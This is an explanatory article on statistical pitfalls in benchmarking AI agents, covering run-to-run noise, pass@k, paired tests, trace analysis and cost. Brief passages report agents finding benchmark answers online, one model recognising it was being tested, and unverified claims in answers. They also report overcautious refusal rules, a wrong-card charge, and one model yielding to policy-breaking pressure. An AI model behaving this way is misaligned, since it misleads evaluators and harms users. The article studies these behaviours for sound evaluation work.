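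Scores on small subsets are much noisier. At Level 3, the hardest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads Claude Opus 4 by 57.7% to 42.3%, but Level 3 has only 26 public questions, so the lead is four questions and each score has a margin of error of about 19 points. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project on training data for agents, evaluated one trained model twice. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks.

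Some developers publish standard errors with their scores. In its announcement of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model for Terminal-Bench-Science, which means a 95% margin of roughly 7 to 10 points on each score. It describes the 29.0% it measured for the older Claude Opus 5 as "within noise" of the 30.0% on the public leaderboard. The same standard applies to any lead one model has over another in such an announcement.

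### How many questions would settle a three-point lead?

Suppose agent A really is 3 points better than agent B, and both score around 65%. A tester gives each agent its own random sample of questions and runs it once on each question. How many questions does each agent need for the tester to detect the difference?

The measured lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But if the true lead were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured lead would fall short about half the time. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. This requires a true lead of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The number of questions per agent is then

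*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (lead)² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.2275 / 0.03² ≈ 3,960.

That is about 4,000 questions per agent, and GAIA has 466 in total. Turning the formula around gives the smallest lead that a test of each size could reliably detect:

| Question set | Questions per agent | Smallest detectable lead near 65% |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, public | 165 | 14.7 points |
| GAIA, hidden | 300 | 10.9 points |
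| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 5.3 points |
| Hypothetical | 3,960 | 3.0 points |

With 165 questions, even a real 10-point improvement has slightly less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result. These figures understate the chance of detecting a real improvement in most published comparisons, because both agents normally answer the same questions. A paired test takes this into account and can need far fewer questions.

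### What repeating a run can't fix

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the uncertainty into its two parts. If an agent attempts each of *n* questions *T* times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

variance = σ²(questions) / *n* + σ²(runs) / (*n* × *T*),

where σ²(questions) measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from question to question, and σ²(runs) measures how erratic it is on the same question. More questions shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second.

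The team measured the two parts by running search agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA's public questions, with 64 attempts at each. For the GPT-5 agent, differences between questions made up 77% of the variance (the intraclass correlation) at Level 1, 75% at Level 2 and 63% at Level 3. For the GPT-4o agent at Level 3, where it scored only 6.6%, the share was 30%, so most of the variation came from chance.

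If an agent scores 65% on the 165 questions and 75% of the variance comes from the questions, its 95% margin of error is 7.3 points after one run, 6.5 after five and 6.3 after sixty-four, where it would stay even with unlimited runs.

Treating every attempt as a new question, and so dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by the total number of attempts, makes the margin too small. After 64 runs, it would be 0.9 points, about a seventh of the correct margin. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in another formula in the same paper.

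A tester with a fixed number of attempts should therefore spread them over as many questions as possible. In one of the paper's examples, the standard error from 400 attempts is 68% lower with 100 questions tried four times each than with 10 questions tried 40 times each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) deliberately did the opposite, running each pairing of coding agent and model 52 times on a single task. This is a good way to study how erratic the agents are, but it can't establish which is better at coding in general.

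Repeated runs are more useful when the claim is only about the questions in the benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The question term then drops out, and the same agent's margin falls from 3.6 points after one run to 1.6 after five. A developer would want to know benchmark accuracy when checking whether a change to its harness helped on GAIA.

Repeated runs can also reveal faults that the formula doesn't account for. The formula assumes that success on each question is independent, but if a model provider refuses requests for ten minutes, twenty questions may fail together. The tester would see this only by running the agent again at another time or by reading the traces.

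### Sixty thousand attempts at the same tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores change between identical runs. They tested twelve configurations, combining three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

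Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of each next token. These are some of the results:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 21.4% | 23.9% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.8% | 22.3% | 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 28.8% | 31.4% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 18.2% | 20.4% | 21.4% |
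| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 61.8% | 63.5% | 65.0% |

In each of the twelve configurations, the highest and lowest runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a developer could report an improvement of 2 or 3 points without having changed anything.

Runs of the same task can differ even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next token. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, occasionally change which token is most likely, and one changed token can change the outcome. In two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved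 the task. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trace.

The standard deviation between runs (the typical distance of one run from the average) was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. From that median, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. By the same arithmetic, a 3-point improvement takes 4. These numbers apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

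The experiment covered only coding agents, and neither harness summarized or cut long conversations, as commercial ones often do. There is less evidence from newer models, but it is similar. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, repeated its full test three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Regrading saved traces three times produced standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, so a judge model can add about as much noise as the agent does. Neither source of noise changed the models' order.

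### One attempt, several attempts and a vote

Developers can also use the variation between attempts to get a higher score. Suppose an agent attempts four questions five times each:

| Question | Correct attempts | Wrong answers | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | Right |
| B | 4 | One | 80% | 100% | 60% | Right |
| C | 2 | Three, all different | 40% | 70% | 10% | Right |
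| D | 1 | The same one four times | 20% | 40% | 0% | Wrong |
| **Average** | | | **60%** | **77.5%** | **42.5%** | **75%** |

Pass@1 is the share of questions solved when the agent attempts each once. The best estimate of it is the average over all attempts, here 12 out of 20. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do. With *m* recorded attempts at a question, of which *c* are correct, the formulas are

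pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. On question C there are ten ways to choose two of the five attempts. Three of these pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 70%, and one contains only correct answers, so pass^2 is 10%. The benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

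If *k* is five, the same twenty attempts give the agent a pass@5 of 100% and a pass^5 of 25%.

Voting means submitting the most common answer. It improved the result on question C, because the wrong answers were all different, but it always failed on question D, which single runs sometimes got right. OpenAI's "cons@64" score for deep research was apparently a vote of this kind. A product can offer voting to its users, since voting doesn't require knowing the right answer. Users only benefit from pass@k if someone can recognize the correct attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can often do that, but a person who asked for Ostrum's passenger numbers usually can't.

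Real agents show equally large gaps. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The pass@1 alone does not determine the other two figures. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, a pass@1 of 34.4% would have implied a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

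Pass^k matters most to a company that wants an agent to work unattended, while pass@k suits someone who can check several drafts and keep the best. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both alongside pass@1. A developer can't fairly compare its own voting or pass@5 score with a rival's pass@1 score.

### Publishing the best of five runs

A developer can gain a smaller advantage by running the whole benchmark five times and publishing the highest score. Each score is genuine, but the highest of five is above the average by definition, and statistical theory predicts by how much. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the highest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the agent's true average. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median of 1.5 points, this gives:

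| Runs to choose from | Average gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |

A developer whose agent really solves 60% of the tasks would therefore report 61.7% on average. If a rival has an equally good agent and publishes its only run, all six runs are equally likely to be the highest. Five of them belong to the first developer, so its published score will be higher than the rival's five times in six, ignoring ties. The real data fit this reasonably well. Among the configurations in the table above, the best of ten runs was 1.0 to 2.9 points above the average.

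Choosing the best whole run raises a score much less than using pass@k, which effectively picks the best attempt for each task. DeepSWE-preview's best run in R2E-Gym scored 37.0%, while its pass@5 was 52.9%.

Reporting the best run is reasonable when the purpose is to find something new. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which has agents try to improve machine-learning models used in science, describes itself as "a discovery probe rather than a leaderboard" because it focuses mainly on whether the best run contains a new insight. When it repeated runs on six benchmarks, gains from better engineering mostly recurred, while gains from new insights varied more. But a customer will get an ordinary run, so an average is a better guide to what they can expect.

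### How consistent are agents on GAIA?

Two agents that both average 60% can behave differently. One may solve the same 60% of the questions every time, while the other has a 60% chance on each question. The first is easier to work with because users can learn which questions to give it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference. They tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 public questions and τ-bench's customer-service tasks, running each benchmark five times per model and setting the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

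Their measure of outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = average over all questions of (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is now the share of the five runs in which the agent got that question right. A question that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. Four successes or four failures out of five score 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The invented agent above, with 5, 4, 2 and 1 correct attempts, would score 0.44.

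An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula. It compared an estimate of the variance that was too large for this purpose with the largest variance possible, so the result was negative whenever the five runs didn't all have the same outcome. The code replaced negative results with zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got no more credit than one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently noticed the error. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now uses the corrected formula, so its figures aren't comparable with those from the preprint.

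The Princeton team also blocked three ways the agent could find GAIA's answers. The file describing each task included the correct answer, the paths to attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and the agent could open online copies of the answers.

These are the corrected GAIA results for five of the models, from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and Princeton University's GAIA table:

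| Model | Average accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 |

GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less consistent. Its consistency score of 0.60 over five runs means that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 42% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the range is 17% to 25%.

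Across all 15 models, outcome consistency on GAIA ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. The least accurate model, at 12.9%, ties for the highest consistency because failing the same questions every time counts as consistent. Five different wrong answers to a question also count as perfectly consistent, since the score depends only on whether each answer is right. A bug can also raise the score. Princeton found that a missing software component had made its harness fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and an agent that always fails those tasks counts as perfectly consistent on them.

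Outcome consistency isn't fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. A model that averages 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55, while one that averages 50% could score close to zero. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy.

The study's main conclusion is about a broader reliability score, which combines an agent's consistency, its ability to cope with faults and reworded instructions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed on both. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. However, the study used only one harness per benchmark, and another could produce a different pattern. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that setting the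 temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy.

The consistency scores can also be used to estimate how many runs a GAIA comparison needs. They imply that a single run's score typically differs from the model's average by about 1.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.8 points for GPT-5.5. To detect a 3-point difference between two agents on these 165 questions with 80% power, a tester would need about 6 runs of each agent if both varied as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about 14 if both varied as much as GPT-5.5.

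## What do task-level results show that an average hides?

Three agents could all score 65%: one that solves the same tasks every time, one that ran out of time on a tenth of them, and one that copied some of its answers. To tell them apart, a reader needs the result of every task. A complete task-level record has one row for each attempt at each task. For the Velden question, a row might look like this:

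| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | Question 37 | Matches this attempt with a rival's attempt at the same question |
| Attempt number | 2 of 3 | Shows whether the agent succeeds every time |
| Answer | Ostrum, 4,112 | Lets an outsider grade it again |
| Grade | Correct | Shows which agent solved which task |
| Cost | $0.84 | Shows which tasks were expensive |
| Errors | One blocked page, no timeout | Separates the agent's failures from its provider's |
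| Trace | Link to the full record | Shows how the agent got its answer |

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding what the grader saw, the criteria it applied and what it decided.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A solves 107 of GAIA's 165 public questions and agent B solves 99. These totals fit many different sets of results, including these two:

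| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 97 | 10 | 2 | 56 | 0.04 |
| Second case | 77 | 30 | 22 | 36 | 0.33 |

A leads by eight questions in both cases, but the lead is much more convincing in the first. Only the questions that exactly one agent solved help show which is better, and there are 12 of these in the first case and 52 in the second. If the agents were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to go to either one. It would then be unusual for A to win 10 of 12, but not 30 of 52.

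This is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. The exact version, with the formula as *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gives it, is

p = 2 × [C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *s*)] / 2^*m*,

where *m* is the number of tasks that only one agent solved and *s* is the smaller of the two agents' counts. (If the result is above 1, p is 1.) In the first case, *m* is 12 and *s* is 2, so p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 = 0.039. In other words, equally good agents would produce a split at least this lopsided about 4% of the time.

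The averages aren't enough to calculate this result because they don't determine the split. With totals of 107 and 99, the split could be anything from 8 against 0, where p is 0.008, to 66 against 58, where p is 0.53. Someone who has only the averages must treat the agents as if they had answered unrelated sets of questions. That gives a p of about 0.36 for either split and misses the good evidence in a split of 8 against 0.

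Testing two agents on the same tasks makes a difference between them easier to detect, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains that two agents' results tend to rise and fall together from task to task, and that subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared variation. Detecting a 3-point lead took about 4,000 questions per agent when each agent answered separate questions. If both answer the same questions, it takes about 860 when one agent succeeds and the other fails on 10% of them, and about 2,600 when this happens on 30%.

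### A smaller lead with stronger evidence

La, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *GameEngineBench*, published these counts for every pair of 11 coding agents. Each agent attempted the same 110 game-programming tasks once. Three of the 55 comparisons show how little the size of a lead can reveal:

| Comparison | Lead | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
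| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort, and the same model at high effort | 10 tasks | 11 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort, and Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 11 tasks | 20 | 9 | 0.061 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5, max effort, and GPT-5.5, high effort | 13 tasks | 21 | 8 | 0.024 | 0.482 |

The smallest of the three leads has the strongest evidence. The two versions of Opus 4.8 solved mostly the same tasks, and when only one of them solved a task, it was nearly always the one with more reasoning effort.

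The last column corrects for the number of comparisons. If all 11 agents had been equally good, the 55 pairwise tests would still have produced two or three p-values below 0.05 by chance. La and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which raises each p-value according to how many tests there are. After the correction, 27 of the 55 pairs differed significantly. The top four agents did not differ significantly from each other, although Fable 5 scored 46.4% and the fourth agent 31.8%.

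The paper says to read the order of those four as a tie, which is a little too strong, because the test's failure to separate them doesn't show that they are equal. Someone who had planned from the start to compare only Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 at high effort could reasonably use the uncorrected p-value of 0.024, but not someone who noticed the gap after looking through the whole table.

The counts also matter to a customer who could use more than one agent. GPT-5.5 at high effort solved eight tasks that Fable 5 failed, so the two together solved 59 tasks, while Fable 5 alone solved 51. Some of those eight successes may be due to luck, since each agent tried each task only once.

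### When the paired test misleads

The test treats each task as separate evidence. If ten questions depend on one archive and the archive blocks agent B, B loses all ten for the same reason, but the test counts them as ten independent losses. An agent's own behavior can also cause related failures. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permissions, gives the example of a model that derives a general rule about refusing based on its instructions and then applies it across many tasks.

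Repeated attempts aren't separate evidence either, so three attempts at the Velden question must be combined into one result before the test. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for deep-research agents, takes the majority outcome of three runs on each of its 268 questions. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 (20.1%) was significantly better than GPT-5.2 (10.6%) but not significantly better than Gemini Flash (18.4%, p = 0.243). Taking the majority treats two successes out of three the same as three out of three. Averaging keeps that difference, but the result is no longer pass or fail, so it needs a different paired test.

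Both agents must also get the same task, which a shared identifier doesn't guarantee. A reviewer found that one of Jarmak's own planned experiments used the same task names for both systems but altered the code given to one of them. A question about the live web has a similar problem if one agent answers it in March and the other in September.

Even without a formal test, task results can show that a lead depends on a single task. In another of Jarmak's experiments, one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 across five tasks, or 0.27 in total. It led by 0.300 on one task, so it was slightly behind on the other four combined. When Jarmak ran everything three more times, the difference on that task disappeared and the average lead fell to 0.0035.

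### Tasks that disappear from the total

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 62, answers 25 incorrectly, runs out of time on 5, refuses 4 and loses 4 to errors at the model provider. Its score is 62% if the tester counts every task, 64.6% if the tester leaves out the provider errors, or 71.3% if the tester counts only the tasks the agent answered. A developer could publish any of these as the agent's accuracy.

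Whether to count a timeout or a refusal as a failure depends on the claim being tested. A customer who needs an answer within twenty minutes should count a timeout as a failure, and a refusal is no more useful to someone who wanted the work done. But a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Kirgis and colleagues describe researchers at the UK AI Security Institute who had underestimated what models could do in a cybersecurity test because some models refused the task and others stopped working on it.

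Provider errors are different because another attempt might succeed. La and colleagues reran attempts that had failed because of infrastructure faults or usage limits, and graded every other attempt, including timeouts, as it stood when it ended. This rule is sensible if testers set it in advance and apply it to every agent. Otherwise a tester might look for reasons to rerun an attempt only when their preferred agent fails.

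Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, tested the same open models through different providers and counted errors as failures. Scores differed between providers, partly because some cut replies short or rejected requests when busy. Epoch AI normally tries to resolve all such errors before publishing a score.

An average can hide tasks that the agent never attempted. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If an agent scored 70% on 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. That range is wider than many of the leads developers advertise. A fair comparison with a rival agent would drop the same 23 problems from the rival's results, which is possible only if the developer identifies them and the rival's developer has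 published results for each problem.

### What HAL found in its traces

A grade shows whether an agent succeeded, but you have to read the trace to find out how. HAL's traces contain about 2.5 billion tokens, far more than people could read, so Kapoor and colleagues used a judge model to analyze a sample. Their main analysis of failures covered 1,634 traces from three benchmarks: CORE-Bench, AssistantBench (time-consuming web searches) and SciCode (scientific programming).

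They started with a simple question, such as whether the agent had followed its instructions, and refined it against real traces until it became a set of yes-or-no steps. GPT-5 then applied those steps to each trace. To check the judge, people read samples of the traces it had flagged:

- On AssistantBench, 87% of 49 flags for violated instructions were correct.
- On τ-bench, which the team analyzed separately, 94% of 36 such flags were correct.
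- On CORE-Bench, all 31 flags for a different behavior, agents checking their own results, were correct.

Most flags in these samples were right, but people read only flagged traces, so the samples don't show how many cases the judge missed. The published checks also don't cover the flags for obstacles in the environment, such as crashing browsers, missing files and software that won't install. Those flags produced one of the study's best-known findings, that agents met at least one such obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

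| Benchmark | Obstacle, failed tasks | Obstacle, successful tasks | Violation, failed tasks | Violation, successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% | 62.8% | 28.1% |

(On SciCode, where agents rarely solved a whole task, "successful" means that the agent solved at least one part.)

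On SciCode, agents also met obstacles in 28% of the tasks where they succeeded, so an obstacle often didn't stop them. The large gap between failed and successful tasks on AssistantBench is partly due to the definition, because the judge flagged an obstacle only if the agent never gave a final answer. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that removing an obstacle might not have led to success, since the agent could have failed at the next step. The 40% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of failures these obstacles caused, assuming the judge found most of the obstacles.

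The violations also differ in kind. On CORE-Bench, a violation meant a final report in the wrong format, such as text where the task required a number. On AssistantBench, a typical violation was naming the nearest bar and stating that it had wheelchair access without checking any source. The judge flagged violations in 44.7% of successful AssistantBench tasks, so many answers that got credit may have included something the agent hadn't verified, which the score doesn't show.

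The traces also contained eight cases on AssistantBench where an agent found the answer to its question in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Finding an answer doesn't always raise the score. In one published example, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a paper's summary and decided not to use it. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized that it was reading a dataset for testing AI systems, noted the answer and then searched for confirmation.

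The most serious discovery was a leak in the harness. The official software for τ-bench includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples of customer-service conversations. Through trace analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that some of these examples were tasks from the benchmark itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on tests with that harness, and they threw out all the results. The scores alone would probably not have raised suspicion, since the leak would just have made the agents look better.

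Traces can also show that a harness lowered scores. AssistantBench tells agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the harness told them to write an answer and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some agents explained what they couldn't find, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

**Agents can fail in very different ways.** On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing and an agent that harms the customer can both get zero. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Kirgis and colleagues later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed all five attempts on about the same share of these tasks. But when the simulated customer pressed for something against the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. This comparison used only 13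 tasks, so the factor of four is rough, but an airline would still have good reason to prefer Gemini.

### When the task is wrong

Task-level results can also expose faults in the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues looked for τ-bench airline tasks that almost no agent solved, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. A strong agent might fail such a task because the answer key contradicted the written policy the agent followed. The team used these patterns to write instructions for two judge models, which read the traces of failed attempts. People then checked every task.

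Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had faults. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Nearly all of this increase comes from the smaller denominator. The two averages imply that the models had a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so removing them was bound to almost double the score. The correction is fair if the tasks are faulty, but it may be one-sided, because the judge models reviewed only failed attempts and would have missed tasks where the grader accepts bad work. Zhu and colleagues found such tasks in the same benchmark, including ones that an agent could pass by returning nothing.

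The search also shows why people should confirm what a judge model finds. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, and people agreed with 23 of those. It found nearly all the faulty tasks, but removing everything it flagged would also have removed 12 sound ones. People also disagreed with each other about some tasks. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25, a team at Amazon had independently flagged 24, and 20 tasks were on both lists.

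### Publishing results without giving away the test

How much a developer or leaderboard can safely publish depends on the kind of record:

| What to publish | What outsiders can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two counts for each pair of agents | Run the paired test | Very little |
| A grade for each task | Also find missing tasks and compare repeated runs | Helps developers work out hidden answers |
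| Each agent's answers | Also grade the answers again | Reveals likely answers to hidden questions |
| Full traces | Also look for copied answers and faulty harnesses | Can reveal answers, trade secrets and private data |

A developer can publish the first two rows for public questions with almost no effort. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* page has a grid for each agent, with one cell per task, colored by how consistent the agent's results were. If a leaderboard published a grade for each hidden question, a developer could see exactly which of its answers were right, keep those, and change the rest. The leaderboard could avoid most of this problem by publishing only the two counts for each pair.

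Full traces are harder to share because they can reveal a test's answers. Kapoor and colleagues publish all of HAL's traces as encrypted files, with a script on the same website that anyone can use to decrypt them. The encryption stops web scrapers from reading the traces, so the answers are less likely to end up in training data or search results. It won't stop a developer that deliberately trains on them. This is a good compromise for tests like GAIA's public questions, whose answers are already available, but it is too weak for questions that must stay secret.

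When traces contain sensitive details, Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing those details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. They argue that companies should normally be expected to do this when they release a model, because otherwise the public has to take their benchmark results on trust. The leaderboards for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench have begun to release traces with their scores.

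Removing details can make results harder to verify, however. A company may regard its prompts as trade secrets, but an evaluator who can't see the instructions may be unable to tell whether the agent broke them. In the harness with the leaked τ-bench tasks, for example, the leak was in the prompt. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement and sees everything can therefore establish more than a member of the public who gets an edited version. Privacy is less of a problem when the customers are invented, as on τ-bench, than when a company tests an agent on its real customers' emails.

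La and colleagues released the verdict on each of the 1,210 attempts, along with the grader and its tests, so anyone can recompute all 55 comparisons. They kept their agents' traces private because the traces were large and contained other people's material. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the team's own search of the traces, which found no agent opening the hidden tests or solutions. That search covered 1,202 attempts, because the other eight ran out of time without saving a trace.

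## How should cost enter the comparison?

An agent can outperform another on many tasks simply because more money was spent running it. On the Velden question, extra money could pay for five attempts and a vote among the answers, longer reasoning before each step, or thirty more searches, one of which might find the annual report.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) argued that every comparison of agents should control for cost, because retries can raise an agent's score. One of its examples was AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

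They then tested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) ran the model's code on sample tests. If the code failed, they debugged it, explored alternatives or had the model reflect on its mistake. The team compared them with three much simpler strategies:

- **Retry:** ask the same model again, up to five times, until the code passes the sample tests.
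- **Warming:** do the same, but raise the temperature a little each time so that the attempts differ more.
- **Escalation:** start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one whenever the code fails.

Over five runs, warming's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The papers introducing these agents had not reported cost as a main result, and the team knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of the three simple strategies. Researchers had been crediting planning and reflection with gains that repeated attempts could also produce.

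This result may not apply to research agents, which usually have no sample tests for deciding when to stop retrying. Elaborate methods may also help on harder programming tasks, according to the paper.

In *New paper*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the researchers reported that plots of accuracy against cost had become "increasingly common" within two months of their first post on the subject. But in the 2025 HAL paper, Kapoor and colleagues found that evaluations rarely report cost.

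### Three ways to combine cost and accuracy

The HAL paper gives the accuracy and total cost of 23 runs on GAIA's 165 public questions. These five all used the HAL Generalist Agent harness:

| Model | Correct answers | Total cost | Cost per correct answer | Cost of each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | $7.80 | $0.14 | – |
| o4-mini, high effort | 90 | $59.39 | $0.66 | $1.43 |
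| o4-mini, low effort | 96 | $73.26 | $0.76 | $2.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 106 | $122.49 | $1.16 | $4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4, high effort | 107 | $665.89 | $6.22 | $543.40 |

(The last column compares each model with the one above it.)

Accuracy at a fixed budget is the simplest measure. With $75 for the whole test, or about 45 cents per question, the best choice is o4-mini at low effort. With $125 it is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 becomes the best choice only at $665.89.

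But choosing among finished runs only approximates a fixed-budget test, because these agents ran without those limits. An agent limited to 45 cents per question might search less and still do well. A proper test sets the limit in advance, as SWE-Agent did by capping each attempt at $4.

A comparison with a fixed budget should also let testers spend the money that a cheaper agent saves. For the price of Opus 4's single run, a tester could run Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times and submit the most common answer to each question. HAL's table doesn't include this setup, but it would be a fairer comparison for Opus 4 than a single run of Sonnet.

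**Cost per correct answer** is the total cost, including money spent on questions the agent got wrong, divided by the number of correct answers. It is $665.89 / 107 = $6.22 for Opus 4 and $122.49 / 106 = $1.16 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This measure leaves out the cost of dealing with wrong answers, so it favors cheap agents that usually fail. Gemini 2.0 Flash looks like the best value at 14 cents, although it got two-thirds of the questions wrong. Suppose checking each answer takes $2.50 of a person's time and always reveals whether it is right. The cost per correct answer is then $7.78 for Gemini, $5.05 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $10.08 for Opus 4. Gemini now costs more than Sonnet because someone has to check about three of its answers, on average, to get one that is right.

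**The cost frontier**, which many papers call the Pareto frontier, is the set of agents that no other agent, or random mixture of agents, beats on accuracy at the same or lower cost. It lets readers compare agents without combining cost and accuracy into one number. The five agents in the table make up HAL's frontier for GAIA, and the other 18 runs are off it.

The most accurate agent is always on the frontier, however expensive it is, so being on the frontier isn't reason enough to choose an agent. The last column of the table is more useful for that choice. Moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 bought one more correct answer for $543.40, and a one-question lead could easily be luck, so the extra accuracy may not be real.

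### How a random mixture works

DeepSeek V3 scored 36.4% for $29.27 in the same harness. No single agent in the table scored higher for less, so it might seem to belong on the frontier. But a tester could use a weighted coin to send each question to one of two other agents. If a share *q* of the questions goes to agent B and the rest to agent A, the expected results are

cost = (1 − *q*) × cost(A) + *q* × cost(B)

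accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy(A) + *q* × accuracy(B).

Sending 41.6% of the questions to o4-mini at high effort and the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash has an expected cost of $29.27, the same as DeepSeek V3, and an expected accuracy of 41.8%, 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3. On a graph of accuracy against cost, mixtures of the two agents form the straight line between them, and DeepSeek V3 is below that line.

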